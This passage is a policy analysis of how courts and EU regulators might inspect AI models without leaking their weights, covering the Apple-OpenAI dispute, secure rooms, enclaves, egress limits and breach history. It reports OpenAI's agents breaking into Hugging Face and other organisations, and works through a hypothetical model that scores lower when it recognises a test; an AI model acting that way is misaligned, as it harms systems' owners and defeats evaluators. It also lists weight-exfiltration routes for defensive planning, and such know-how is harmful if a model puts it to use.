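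Later that month, OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed information during the case after Judge Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction, according to Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026). The agreement also covered forensic images of devices belonging to 14 employees. TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI* reports that Davila said a request to inspect every device that might hold Apple's secrets was excessive.

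A second discovery order in October let Apple's lawyers examine Liu's personal Mac mini and his activity on ChatGPT, Claude, Codex and OpenClaw since 23 January, according to TecnoAndroid's *Apple contro OpenAI, il giudice autorizza l'esame di un Mac mini*. These records can show what Liu typed into an AI tool, and Apple can read them without any model's weights. Neither October order gave Apple access to OpenAI's models, because the case is about hardware.

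Judges sometimes refuse to allow even copies of devices. In *Apple Inc. v. Rivos, Inc. et al*, a 2023 dispute with a chip company, the court denied Apple's request for forensic images of devices and storage that had held its confidential information, finding the images unnecessary and disproportionate to the needs of the case. In the OpenAI case, the defendants had already collected the first set of images, so handing them over was less of a burden, and Davila took seriously the risk that logs and other traces would disappear.

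On 30 November, Apple asked to expand its complaint from 104 secrets to at least 481, a change the court still had to approve, according to Realtid's *Apple: Ex-chefen kopierade tiotusentals hemliga filer*. Apple says early discovery uncovered the additional thefts, Clough (2026) reports in *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware*. Many of the new claims concern Apple's own files, which it says Tan copied to his personal computer. Apple could recognise those files without studying OpenAI's designs, so the longer list doesn't prove that it was using discovery to search for new claims. If Apple starts to claim features it first saw in OpenAI's designs, the judge should be more suspicious.

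OpenAI had filed its own trade secret claims against Apple three days earlier. According to Weld (2026), in *OpenAI Says Apple Uses Suits To Curb Employee Movement*, OpenAI also accused Apple of encouraging staff to keep work data on personal devices so that Apple could sue them if they left. Each company can now ask to inspect the other's work, which gives both a reason to accept strict limits on inspection. The trial is due to start in July 2027.

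### Whether rivals misuse what they see

The best-known breach of a protective order between technology rivals exposed contract terms rather than code. During Apple's patent case against Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers at Quinn Emanuel sent their client an expert report without blacking out all the confidential terms of Apple's patent licences, including one with Nokia. The report reached many Samsung employees who had no right to see it. In 2014, Magistrate Judge Paul Grewal made the firm pay Apple's and Nokia's costs, about $2 million. He didn't find that the firm had leaked the terms on purpose.

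A careful order can still fail because of one badly edited document, and the people who learned the terms still knew them after the sanction. No equally famous case involves a rival's expert or lawyer inspecting source code and then using it in a competing product. This is some evidence that professional penalties work, since experts who review code depend on lawyers trusting them. But courts keep no central register of breaches, and many disputes end under seal or in a settlement.

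The small number of known cases is a poor guide to how often misuse happens, because misuse can go undetected. Alsup warned that misuse of Waymo's files might be "virtually untraceable", because Uber could present any breakthrough as its own work or as the result of Levandowski's talent. He was writing about an employee who had the files, and an expert who remembers one training method would be even harder to catch.

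### Testing whether one model learned from another

Suppose laboratory A claims that laboratory B trained a model on answers from A's model (distillation). A would probably sue for breach of its terms of use, because answers sent to customers are hard to call secret. California's particularity rule might then not apply, but the judge could still require A to name the accounts, dates and model version before anyone inspects B's model.

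A neutral expert can test the claim without holding either model's weights. The expert picks 1,000 prompts at random from the logs of the accounts A suspects, along with the answer A's model gave to each. The expert then runs the same preserved version of A's model, on the same settings, to generate a new answer to each prompt. Nobody outside A has seen these new answers, so B can't have trained on them.

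B's machines run B's model on each answer and return the probability it assigns to each token. If B never trained on A's answers, its model should give the old answer a higher probability than the new one in about 500 of the 1,000 comparisons, give or take 16. Both answers came from the same model, so a general similarity between the laboratories' models wouldn't favour either. If B never trained on A's answers, the old answer would score higher in 560 or more comparisons less than one time in 10,000.

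With 500 tokens per answer, the test produces a million numbers, or about 4 MB. Neither laboratory needs to see the other's weights or training data, and A's lawyers need only the final count and a description of the method. Each side's expert should be able to check the code. The neutral expert should also take the logs directly from A's storage, because A could otherwise choose answers that B's model happens to favour.

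A count near 500 wouldn't clear B, since models often retain little of a text that appeared only once in their training data, and B may have rewritten the answers before training on them. A high count would justify letting the neutral expert search B's training records for the answers and find out how B got them. B might have collected them through the suspected accounts, or from public websites where A's customers had posted them.

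## Setting up an inspection without handing over the weights

In that distillation test, laboratory B's own machines produce the evidence against B, so A has to trust that B loaded the right model. The same problem arises whenever a developer keeps the weights during an inspection. The inspector has to worry about a rigged test, in addition to the developer's worry about theft. Tlaie and Farrell (2025) therefore treat protecting the evaluators, as well as the model, as part of securing a remote evaluation.

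### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Who has custody | What the inspector can do | Who could cheat | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research interface | Developer | The analyses the interface offers, from anywhere | The developer, by swapping the model or reading the tests; a thief with the inspector's login | Probabilities and fine-tuning are practical; activations and gradients are still experimental |
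| Secure room at the developer's site | Developer | Any analysis the room's machines can run | The developer, by tampering with the machines; the inspector, by smuggling data out | Usable now, at the cost of travel, a dedicated server and staff time |
| Secure enclave | Whoever holds the machine, though they can't normally read the weights | Only what the approved programs allow | Whoever holds the machine, through a physical attack | Workable for small jobs, awkward for frontier models |
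| Copy on the inspector's machines | Inspector | Anything | The inspector's staff and suppliers; the developer, by supplying the wrong file | Technically simple, but needs a server with several accelerators and a guarded site |

An interface requires the fewest resources from the inspector, and the developer can limit it tightly. Charnock and colleagues suggest accounts that expire automatically and permissions that cover only what each evaluator's role requires. But the developer controls everything between the inspector's query and the result, and the inspector can't run analyses that the interface's designers didn't foresee.

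A secure room gives the inspector more freedom and a chance to see the machines, but the inspection can take longer than planned. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI. It grew to six days over three visits, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The developer has to supply staff as well as a room. Charnock and colleagues warn that the people who know how to set up the safeguards may be busy, and recommend one liaison to coordinate the work.

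For white-box questions, a secure room is usually the best choice at present. Inspectors can do nearly everything there that they could do with a copy, and the weights stay behind the developer's existing defences. An enclave could eventually give both sides better guarantees, but few inspectors could rely on one for a model with a trillion weights.

### How much data may leave

When inspectors work through an interface or in a secure room, the developer's main protection is an egress limit, a cap on the data that can leave. Copying out a 1 TB weight file would take about 2.2 hours at 1 gigabit per second, but 1,000 days if a gateway lets out only 1 GB a day.

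The daily limit is weaker than it looks. A thief who can compress the file tenfold, as RAND advises developers to assume, needs only 100 days. If each of five inspectors has a separate allowance of 1 GB a day, a thief who controls all five accounts needs 20 days. The daily limit should therefore cover the whole team. The inspection should also have a cap on total data, because a daily limit alone lets more data out if the inspection overruns.

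The cap also determines how inspectors have to work, because raw activations are bulky. If a model has 100 layers and produces 16,384 values in each, at two bytes per value, its activations take up about 3.3 MB per token. The activations for 300,000 tokens, or 150 answers of 2,000 tokens, take up as much space as the weight file. Under a limit of 1 GB a day, an inspector could take out the activations for about 300 tokens daily, less than a page of text.

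So the analysis has to run inside, and only small results should leave. To test whether a model recognises that a user is a child, an inspector might record one layer's values at the end of each of 10,000 conversations, producing about 330 MB of data. The inspector can train a classifier on some of that data where it is stored, then take out one score per conversation. At four bytes each, the 10,000 scores total 40 KB, about one eight-thousandth the size of the recordings.

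A cap on bytes also keeps a thief from working out the weights indirectly, by recording a layer's inputs and outputs and solving for its table. For a table of 16,384 by 16,384 weights, the thief would need at least 16,384 pairs of recordings, or about 1.07 GB. Stealing the table directly would take only 268 MB, at one byte per weight.

Several things can still get past the cap:

- **Hidden data in results.** A score printed to 15 digits can carry about 50 bits, and one printed to three digits only about 10. Rounding the scores removes most of the space in which a dishonest program could hide something.
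- **Ordinary answers.** A gigabyte holds roughly 250 million tokens of English text. That is no use for rebuilding the weights, but a rival could train its own model on those answers.
- **Drives.** A fast portable drive that writes 1 GB per second can take the whole file in 17 minutes, so a network limit achieves nothing if somebody has left a port open.
- **Phones.** The largest standard QR code holds almost 3 KB. A screen that flashes ten of them a second can pass about 850 MB to a phone camera in an eight-hour day.

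### How an enclave proves what it is running

A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that keeps a program and its data encrypted in memory, so that even the machine's administrators can't normally read them. It can also prove to someone elsewhere which program it has loaded. This proof is called attestation. An inspection could use it as follows:

1. Both sides read the test program and agree on its hash.
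2. The machine loads the program. The processor hashes what it loaded and signs the hash with a secret key tied to the chip. The signed statement includes a random number that the inspector has just chosen, so nobody can reuse an old statement.
3. Each side checks the signature against the manufacturer's records, and the hash against the agreed one.
4. The developer sends the enclave a key to decrypt the weights, and the inspector sends it a key to decrypt the test questions.
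5. The program hashes the weights, runs the tests, and signs the results before releasing them in an agreed format.

The inspector can question the model without seeing its weights or revealing the questions to the developer. With an ordinary interface, the inspector has to trust the developer to run the right model and keep the questions private.

But attestation only shows which program is running, not whether it is safe. If both sides approve a program with a bug that prints the weights, it will still pass attestation. Inspectors also tend to change their tests as they learn, and every change to the program needs a new review and hash. The two sides could instead approve a general tool once and restrict what it can output, although a general tool is harder to check.

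Physical attacks are a more serious problem. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published TEE.fail, an attack that extracts attestation keys from recent Intel server processors by intercepting memory traffic. The equipment costs less than $1,000. The attacker needs physical access to the machine, which one of the two sides normally has during an inspection. A developer with such a key could forge the proof the inspector relies on. If the machine is in the inspector's office, the inspector could use a similar attack to try to get the weights. An enclave therefore still needs a locked cabinet, preferably one that neither side can open alone.

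Large models add to the difficulty because they run across several accelerators, so the protection has to cover the links between the chips too. Charnock and colleagues note that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving tools probably have to become more efficient at large computations. Confidential computing, which includes enclaves, ranked fourth among the priorities Gekker and colleagues collected.

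### Whether it is the right model

An inspector can compare hashes to check that the weights being inspected are the ones customers use, as gambling regulators do with slot machines. The same weights can behave quite differently under different hidden instructions, filters or settings, so the inspector should hash those too and keep the full list of hashes.

Even if the whole list matches, a developer could secretly send the prompts to another model. To catch this, a neutral technician can load the hashed file on a separate machine and rerun some of the prompts, which the inspector picks afterwards. The same weights and settings should assign the same probability to every token, apart from small rounding differences between chips. If the developer had used another model for 1% of the prompts, 300 random reruns would have a 95% chance of including at least one of those prompts.

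An inspector who has only an interface can't do any of this. The best substitute is to send the same prompts through an anonymous customer account and compare the answers. A lasting difference shows that the two services aren't identical, but the cause might only be a filter, not a different model.

### Who can watch, and who keeps the log

The Commission's logging clause doesn't separate security records from records of the inspector's tests. The jointly agreed protocol that BSA proposed could do so by keeping two logs:

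- The first covers connections, opened files and outgoing bytes. The developer's security team can read it immediately and cut the connection if the numbers look wrong.
- The second covers prompts, programs and results. The logging machine encrypts it with the inspector's key, so the developer can store it but not read it.

A third party then helps detect later changes to either log. Each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and the logging machine sends the latest hash to the third party every hour. Anyone who alters, deletes or inserts an entry earlier in the log changes every later hash, so the log no longer matches the third party's record. The third party receives only a few bytes an hour and never holds the prompts, so a thief has little reason to target it.

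A consistent log doesn't prove that every event was recorded, because a program that bypasses the gateway leaves the log consistent. Before the inspection starts, a neutral party should send out a few files of known size, by every route they can think of, and check that the log counts them.

Missing records are also hard to detect when the logging wasn't designed for inspection. METR and Redwood noticed gaps in OpenAI's data and received a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit. That doesn't imply bad faith, since a company can easily lose track of records from more than a thousand agents. If the system had numbered and hashed each transcript when the agent ran, the investigators could have counted the missing ones on the first day.

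The same method protects results. When a test finishes, the machine hashes the results file and immediately gives the inspector the hash, so the inspector can detect any later change. A developer that controls the machine could still alter the results before the machine hashes them, and the reruns by a neutral technician are the main check against that.

### What the EU's Code of Practice allows

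Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 of the Code of Practice, which cover outside evaluators. A developer that signs the Code must have qualified independent evaluators assess its model for systemic risk, unless it has already shown the model to be comparably safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality protocols. Their access can include activations, gradients, logits (the raw scores behind token probabilities), the chain of thought, and the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures.

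The code calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues say can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative.

BSA cited Measure 3.5 to support its claim that the code lets signatories offer an API, testing on their premises, or secure hardware instead of the weights. In the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), Measure 3.5 covers monitoring after a model's release, and Measure 3.2 covers model evaluations. The citation is therefore weaker support for BSA's claim about tests before release, when the weights may be most valuable. BSA's conclusion is still plausible, because evaluators can get every kind of access in the institute's summary without holding the weights file.

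The code also leaves evaluation during much of a model's development to the developer. Signatories run "lighter-touch" evaluations at chosen points, such as after using a certain amount of computing power, and these don't have to follow Appendix 3. They must complete the full assessment at least before release. An outside evaluator may therefore first see a model after the developer has finished training it and set a release date.

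### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company, are meant to arrive earlier and can follow a model through its training. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting them in September 2026, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Later that month, six companies signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and Reuters reports that it didn't specify how the reviews should work.

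Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators will have access comparable to an employee's, and will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds its models. None of this requires a copy of the weights to leave the company. But an evaluator's account may stay open for months, which would give a thief much longer to steal it than a 20-day inspection would. The access should also be comparable to that of an ordinary employee, who can work with a model but not copy it.

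Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. In September, Anthropic was still working out what evaluators could access and how they would report. Anthropic will pay for the work, and it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. But evaluators said in an open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, that embedded evaluators shouldn't do other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Anthropic has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money, which would remove one conflict of interest.

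OpenAI was further behind. In October it said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). That month it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Whoever is right, an evaluator who depends on candid conversations with staff will learn less if the staff fear for their jobs.

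The hardest negotiations have been about publication. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' sources said both companies were still seeking strict control over publications as late as 5 October. They said Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted by 8 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it doesn't seek approval of the full text. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

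The companies are right to worry that an embedded evaluator could carry know-how to a rival. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. The bar seems reasonable, although it shrinks an already small pool of evaluators. Having employees watch the work would give the developer the same information that a split log keeps from it. An observer who can see the door and the ports, but not the screens, would be enough to deter someone from carrying a drive out.

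METR and Redwood's report on the Hugging Face attack shows a subtler kind of influence. OpenAI redacted non-public information, and the two groups edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented on it. They said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they also said that, when deciding on wording and redactions, they considered the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. An evaluator with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about that risk.

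Martino Lena points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that only days before Amodei's commitment, Anthropic had given Britain's AI Security Institute no pre-release access to its Mythos 5.1 model. She allows that both decisions may have been in good faith.

### Hungary's proposal for EU teams

In October 2026, Hungary circulated an informal paper proposing a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The experts would join a model's development and testing, assess its risks, and be able to slow or stop work on a model they judged dangerous, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that their presence would be mandatory.

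Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's technology minister, argued at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December that voluntary promises aren't enough. Hungary's proposal would fix two problems with the current embedded evaluators, because the developer would neither choose them nor be able to remove them. Hungary also wants evaluators to be vetted and given security clearance in advance, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. This would guard against dishonest evaluators better than the Commission's current rules do, but clearance doesn't secure an honest evaluator's laptop.

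The legal basis is less clear. Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers a model that is still in testing, and the Act doesn't empower the Commission to post officials in a laboratory. Most leading developers also keep their main operations in the United States, where EU officials can't enter without consent. A new EU law could make access for embedded teams a condition of selling in Europe. American developers might accept that, but their government could object, and other governments could then demand to send their own teams.

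### One inspection from start to close

Suppose the Commission suspects that a developer's 1 TB model does worse on dangerous tasks when it recognises a test, and tests through an interface haven't shown whether it does. The Commission and the developer agree on 20 working days in a secure room, with two inspectors, a neutral technician, and a total of 1 GB of outgoing data.

Before the first day, the inspectors state their question in writing and list the model versions, tools and forms of output they need, and the technician checks the ports and tests the log with files of known size. It is a bad sign if the developer can't identify the version customers use, or if the inspectors want tools unrelated to their question.

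On day 1, the technician hashes the weights, hidden instructions, filters and settings in the room, then hashes the same items on customer servers that the inspectors pick at random. A mismatch may have an innocent cause, such as a recent update, but the developer should be able to explain it the same day. The inspectors should worry more if the developer insists on choosing the servers.

On **days 2 to 6**, the model attempts 2,000 tasks, each worded once as an exam and once as a customer's request. It solves 62% of the exam versions and 78% of the customer versions, a gap too large to be chance. The technician reruns 300 of the prompts on a separate machine and gets matching output probabilities. The inspectors also plant a few questions about a chemical with an invented name, so that if the developer's public chatbot starts refusing to discuss that name, they will know someone has been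 reading the prompts.

**Days 7 to 15.** The inspectors find an activation pattern that separates the two wordings. Suppressing it raises the exam score to 76%, while suppressing a random pattern of the same size leaves the score at 62%. This is strong evidence that recognising the test lowers the score. The activations never leave the room, and the results fit in a few megabytes.

The developer should be suspicious if an inspector asks to export raw activations, wants a higher limit without naming a test that needs it, or produces outgoing files that look like random data, as encrypted files do. The inspectors have grounds to complain if approving each new tool takes several days, or if the machine restarts without notice and log entries are missing. The technician should then pause the work and save the logs before anyone repairs anything.

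**On days 16 to 19**, the developer sees the findings and the method for the first time and may propose another explanation, such as that the exam wording was harder to understand. The inspectors need to reserve these days so they can test that explanation with harmless tasks in the same two wordings. A developer that asks only about publication, and never about the method, probably has no better explanation.

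On day 20, the technician hashes the model again, closes the inspectors' accounts and checks the logs against the third party's hashes. The technician then compares the total outgoing data with the size of the files the inspectors were allowed to take. If 400 MB left the room and the approved files add up to 12 MB, both sides should treat the difference as a possible theft until someone can explain it. The developer may mark trade secrets in the report, and the report shows where important material was removed.

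## Whether inspectors are held to the developer's security standard

In that 20-day inspection, the weights stay in the developer's room, but the inspectors leave with notes, login details and a report on a weakness in the model. After other inspections, they may hold a copy of the weights. EU law gives developers and regulators almost the same general duty to protect such material. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice also promise specific controls, but most of the people who might inspect them promise very few.

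### What developers must do, promise and can prove

Article 55(1)(d) of the AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* reproduces, requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure. It does not specify which attackers the protection must withstand or which controls it must include.

The security chapter of the EU's code, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), is much more specific. A developer that signs it must set a "Security Goal" stating which attackers its defences should stop. The goal must cover outsiders who don't work for a state, insiders, and "other expected threat actors". That last phrase could include foreign intelligence services, but each developer decides whom to expect, so two signatories might both comply even if only one plans for such services.

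For unreleased weights, the code's controls include:

- a register of every device and location that stores the weights;
- alerts when someone copies them to a device the company doesn't manage;
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip;
- a check at least every six months of which people and programs have access;
- background checks on employees and contractors who could get access.

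A signatory may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same objective, if it justifies the change to the AI Office. It needs regular outside security reviews only where its own expertise is inadequate. The security commitment does not apply if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The code is also voluntary, as its chairs note in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

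Leading developers have published their own security targets. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it had activated its "ASL-3" security standard, with more than 100 controls. The standard aimed to stop most attackers, but excluded both state programmes that single out the company and insiders with trusted access to systems that process the weights. An inspector with a long-lasting account on those systems would be such an insider. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework used RAND's scale and recommended SL2 for models that could help with biological weapons and SL4 for models that could automate AI research. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 listed controls but gave no RAND level. Developers revise these policies often, so anyone arranging an inspection should ask for the current version.

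These are statements by companies about themselves. Many developers also hold certificates such as SOC 2, for which an outside auditor tests the controls a company has described. The auditor doesn't grade those controls by which attackers they can stop, and no public audit appears to place a leading developer at a RAND level. Gekker and colleagues concluded in 2026 that AI companies, other large businesses and governments had not yet adopted systematic security practices for AI. A developer that demands SL3 from an inspector should therefore be ready to show that it has reached SL3 itself.

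### The Commission's own duties

Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to have "adequate and effective cybersecurity measures" for the information they obtain, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*. Read literally, this is slightly stricter than the developer's duty, because the measures must be effective as well as adequate. It clearly covers a copy of the weights on the Commission's servers, but it may not cover weights that officials only reach through an interface, since they never "obtain" them.

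The Commission needs good security even if it never asks for access to a model. Signatories of the code must send the AI Office a report on each model that describes their Security Goal and every security measure they use. They may redact the report only where national security law requires it. Anyone who stole these reports would have a description of the defences around several leading models. A recital in the code provides that the Office will treat such information under Article 78.

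A separate law, Regulation 2023/2841, sets cybersecurity rules for all EU bodies. It entered into force on 7 January 2024, according to an updated summary from the European Parliamentary Research Service (2022). Henna Virkkunen, now the commissioner responsible for AI, was the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the regulation.

The version that the Council of the European Union published requires each body to take measures "commensurate" with its risks. These must include multifactor login as the norm, encryption, tools to detect malware, and security criteria for the software it buys. Counting from entry into force, each body had until September 2025 to take these measures and until January 2026 to approve a cybersecurity plan. The rules cover cloud services and networks cut off from the internet, but not systems for EU classified information. They contain nothing specific to model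 weights and don't define which attackers a body should be able to withstand.

An Interinstitutional Cybersecurity Board monitors compliance. It can issue opinions and warnings, recommend an audit, and in the worst cases recommend that others temporarily stop sending data to the body concerned. The board is an outside check, but not a fully independent one, because the Commission holds one of its 18 seats and provides its secretariat. The board may discuss the results of a body's security assessment only if that body agrees, so a developer about to give the Commission access has no clear way to learn the Commission's results.

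The implementing regulation on model evaluations also leaves gaps in how material is protected in transit. Developers that send documents or source code during proceedings must normally do so digitally, with a qualified electronic signature. The signature proves who sent a file and that nobody has altered it, but doesn't stop others from reading it. The regulation lets the Commission issue technical specifications for transmission, which could require encryption, but doesn't oblige it to issue any.

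Under the same regulation, if the Commission proposes to fine a developer, that developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can also normally see the whole file without redactions, including any documents from rivals. They must sign terms on secrecy and use, and the Commission can keep sensitive documents on its own premises or, in exceptional cases, withhold them. But nobody has to check the security of the computers they use to read the rest.

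### The Commission's experts

Before the European Commission appoints an expert, it must "take into account and assess" whether the expert has, or has access to, internal and external information security protocols. The expert must then keep "appropriate" protocols in place throughout the appointment. The Commission set no minimum level for these protocols, didn't specify which attackers they must withstand, and didn't make them an explicit condition of appointment. An expert with only a short written policy can therefore claim to have protocols.

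The rules are a little stronger than the March 2026 draft. CCIA Europe's *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026) objected that the draft only required the Commission to "take into account" whether protocols existed, and that it disregarded Article 78(2). The final text adds the word "assess" and applies Article 78(2) to experts. CCIA Europe also asked for a requirement that the Commission would verify, and for a provision modelled on Article 32 of the EU's data protection law, which mentions encryption and regular testing, but the Commission adopted neither.

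Evaluators whom a developer hires under the code also need only "appropriate" protocols. But the code lets the developer run background checks on outside evaluators before giving them access to unreleased weights. The implementing regulation doesn't mention such checks for the Commission's own experts, so these experts, whom the developer didn't choose and may trust least, could be vetted less than the evaluators it hires. Gekker and colleagues list personnel vetting adapted to sensitive AI work among what governments and laboratories still need to build together.

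### Courts, law firms and party experts

US procedural rules contain detailed limits on who may see evidence but almost nothing on how to store it. The main federal law on government cybersecurity covers only executive agencies, so the courts follow their own internal policies. A judge can write security terms into a protective order, but those terms normally bind the parties and not the court.

Lawyers also have a professional duty to protect information. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6(c), which many states have adopted, a lawyer must make "reasonable efforts" to prevent unauthorised access to information about a client's case. What counts as reasonable depends on how sensitive the information is, how much further safeguards would cost, and whether they would make it harder to represent the client. The association has also advised that lawyers must tell current clients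 about a serious breach. An opposing developer's weights do not belong to the client, so a developer that wants prompt warning of a breach has to get that duty written into the protective order.

Most technical experts have no licensing body that could discipline them for poor security. They are bound by the undertaking they sign, the order, and their wish to be hired again.

| Who | Attacker assumed | Binding duty | Named controls | Outside check | If they fail |
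|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that signed the code | Non-state outsiders, insiders, and others it expects | Adequate protection (Article 55) | A detailed list, with substitutes allowed | AI Office receives a report; outside review in some cases | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Commission | None named | Adequate and effective measures (Article 78); measures matched to risk (Regulation 2023/2841) | Multifactor login, encryption and others, none specific to weights | Board of EU bodies; possible audit | Warnings, up to a recommended halt to data flows |
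| Appointed expert | None named | Appropriate protocols; Article 78(2) | None | Commission assesses before appointment | Possible loss of the appointment |
| US federal court | None named in the rules of procedure | No general standard for storing evidence | Special handling for highly sensitive documents | None that the parties can use | Little prospect of compensation |
| Law firm | None named | Reasonable efforts; the protective order | Whatever the order lists | Some clients audit their firms; opponents rarely can | Court sanctions, professional discipline, lawsuits |
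| Party expert | None named | Signed undertaking; the protective order | Whatever the order lists | The opponent can object beforehand | Contempt of court; loss of future work |

None of the five kinds of recipient has to specify which attackers its security should withstand. Without a specified attacker, terms like "adequate" and "reasonable" can't be tested.

### Breaches at regulators and courts

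In December 2020, the European Medicines Agency, which was then assessing the first COVID-19 vaccines, disclosed that attackers had broken into its systems. They took documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application, and BioNTech said neither company's own systems had been breached. The Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant* later reported that Russian spies had carried out the attack and had found a way around the agency's two-step login. In January 2021, some of the stolen emails appeared online, and the agency said someone had first altered them in ways that could undermine trust in vaccines.

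This is the closest precedent for an AI inspection. A European regulator held an industry's secrets when they were most valuable, and thieves reached them without breaching the companies' defences. A thief could also change the findings of a stolen evaluation report before publishing it, and the AI Office would then have to prove which version was real. It could do so by publishing a hash of the report when its inspectors finish it.

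Attackers have repeatedly breached the US federal courts' electronic filing system. In January 2021, the judiciary disclosed an apparent compromise, after investigators found that attackers had planted malicious code in SolarWinds' network management software. In 2022, the chairman of the House Judiciary Committee said that three hostile foreign groups had also breached the system in early 2020. In August 2025, the judiciary acknowledged new "sophisticated and persistent" attacks. Press reports said that the intruders had exploited weaknesses known since 2020 and reached sealed records, and that investigators suspected Russia.

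Sealing a document keeps the public and most lawyers from reading it, but an intruder in the filing system can still read it. After the first disclosure, the courts told parties to submit highly sensitive documents on paper or on a drive, and kept them on computers cut off from the network. Such a computer would protect weights better than the filing system, though filing only a hash of the weights is safer still.

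### Breaches at law firms

Law firms attract thieves because they hold many clients' secrets in one place. In 2016, US prosecutors charged three Chinese traders with breaking into New York law firms in 2014 and 2015. According to the prosecutors, the traders used an employee's login details and malicious software to read partners' emails about mergers, then made more than $4 million by trading on the information. An attacker who wanted an opponent's test results could steal them from a lawyer's email in the same way.

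The largest law firm leak was also in 2016, when newspapers published the Panama Papers, about 2.6 terabytes of documents from the Panamanian firm Mossack Fonseca. The firm blamed outside hackers, but nobody has publicly established how the anonymous source got the documents. The leak shows that a law firm can lose more data than a one-terabyte weight file contains.

In August 2020, attackers encrypted more than 970,000 files at the criminal defence firm Tuckers Solicitors and published 60 sets of court documents. The firm had installed an important security update five months late and hadn't required multifactor login for remote access. Britain's data protection regulator was able to fine it £98,000 in 2022 because the files contained personal data. Weights usually aren't treated as personal data, so a firm that lost them through the same mistakes might not face such a fine.

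State-backed attackers target law firms too. In October 2025, the Washington firm Williams & Connolly said that hackers it believed were linked to a state had got into a small number of lawyers' email accounts through a previously unknown flaw. It had no evidence that they had taken client files from its central databases. The hackers got in even though the firm's email was probably about as secure as a well-run office can make it.

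There is no well-known breach involving a party's technical expert, but that is weak evidence that experts have good security. An expert working alone has no security team to notice an intrusion, and few laws would require the expert to announce a loss that didn't involve personal data.

### What happened to the Commission's cloud account

Bloomberg Government's *European Commission’s Data Stolen in Hack on AWS Account* (2026) reports that the Commission had its own breach in March 2026, months after another incident that may have exposed some staff details. The Commission disclosed the earlier incident in February, according to Engadget's *European Commission confirms data breach* (2026).

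CERT-EU (2026), the cybersecurity service for EU bodies, published an unusually full account of the March breach. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, a tool that organisations use to scan software for weaknesses, and the Commission received the altered version through normal software updates. On 19 March, the attackers obtained a key to one of the Commission's Amazon cloud accounts and used it to create another key that would be harder to notice. The Commission's security centre received its first alerts on 24 March, including one about abnormal network traffic. The Commission told CERT-EU the next day and disabled the stolen keys.

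By then the attackers had copied about 92 GB of compressed data, or 340 GB uncompressed. An extortion group published it on 28 March. The data came from websites that the Commission hosts for itself and at least 29 other EU bodies, and included names, email addresses and some messages. The Commission said its internal systems were unaffected. The stolen key could have let the attackers move into other Commission accounts, but CERT-EU found no sign that they did.

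The Commission had less reason to guard these public websites than it would have to guard a model, and a system for inspecting weights should be much harder to reach. Even so, the amount of data taken within days was close to the 100 GB that a compressed one-terabyte weight file might take up.

The last deadline in the 2023 regulation passed two months before the breach. The breach doesn't prove that the Commission had missed any of the deadlines, since an organisation can follow the rules and still install a poisoned update. The regulation's reporting rule clearly did work. It requires the Commission to report significant incidents within 24 hours, and CERT-EU was involved a day after the first alerts.

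The European Court of Auditors found in *Cybersecurity of EU institutions, bodies and agencies* (2022) that preparedness was overall "not commensurate with the threats" and recommended binding rules. Significant incidents had risen more than tenfold between 2018 and 2021, according to Agence Europe. The auditors also warned in *EU bodies must step up their cybersecurity preparedness* (2022) that a weakness in one body can expose others, as happened when one hosting account put data from dozens of bodies at risk.

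The 2023 regulation gave the auditors the binding rules they wanted, although the Commission had proposed it a week before they published their report. It is harder to tell whether security has improved. The auditors also found that preparedness varied widely among EU bodies, so their overall verdict doesn't show how well prepared the Commission was.

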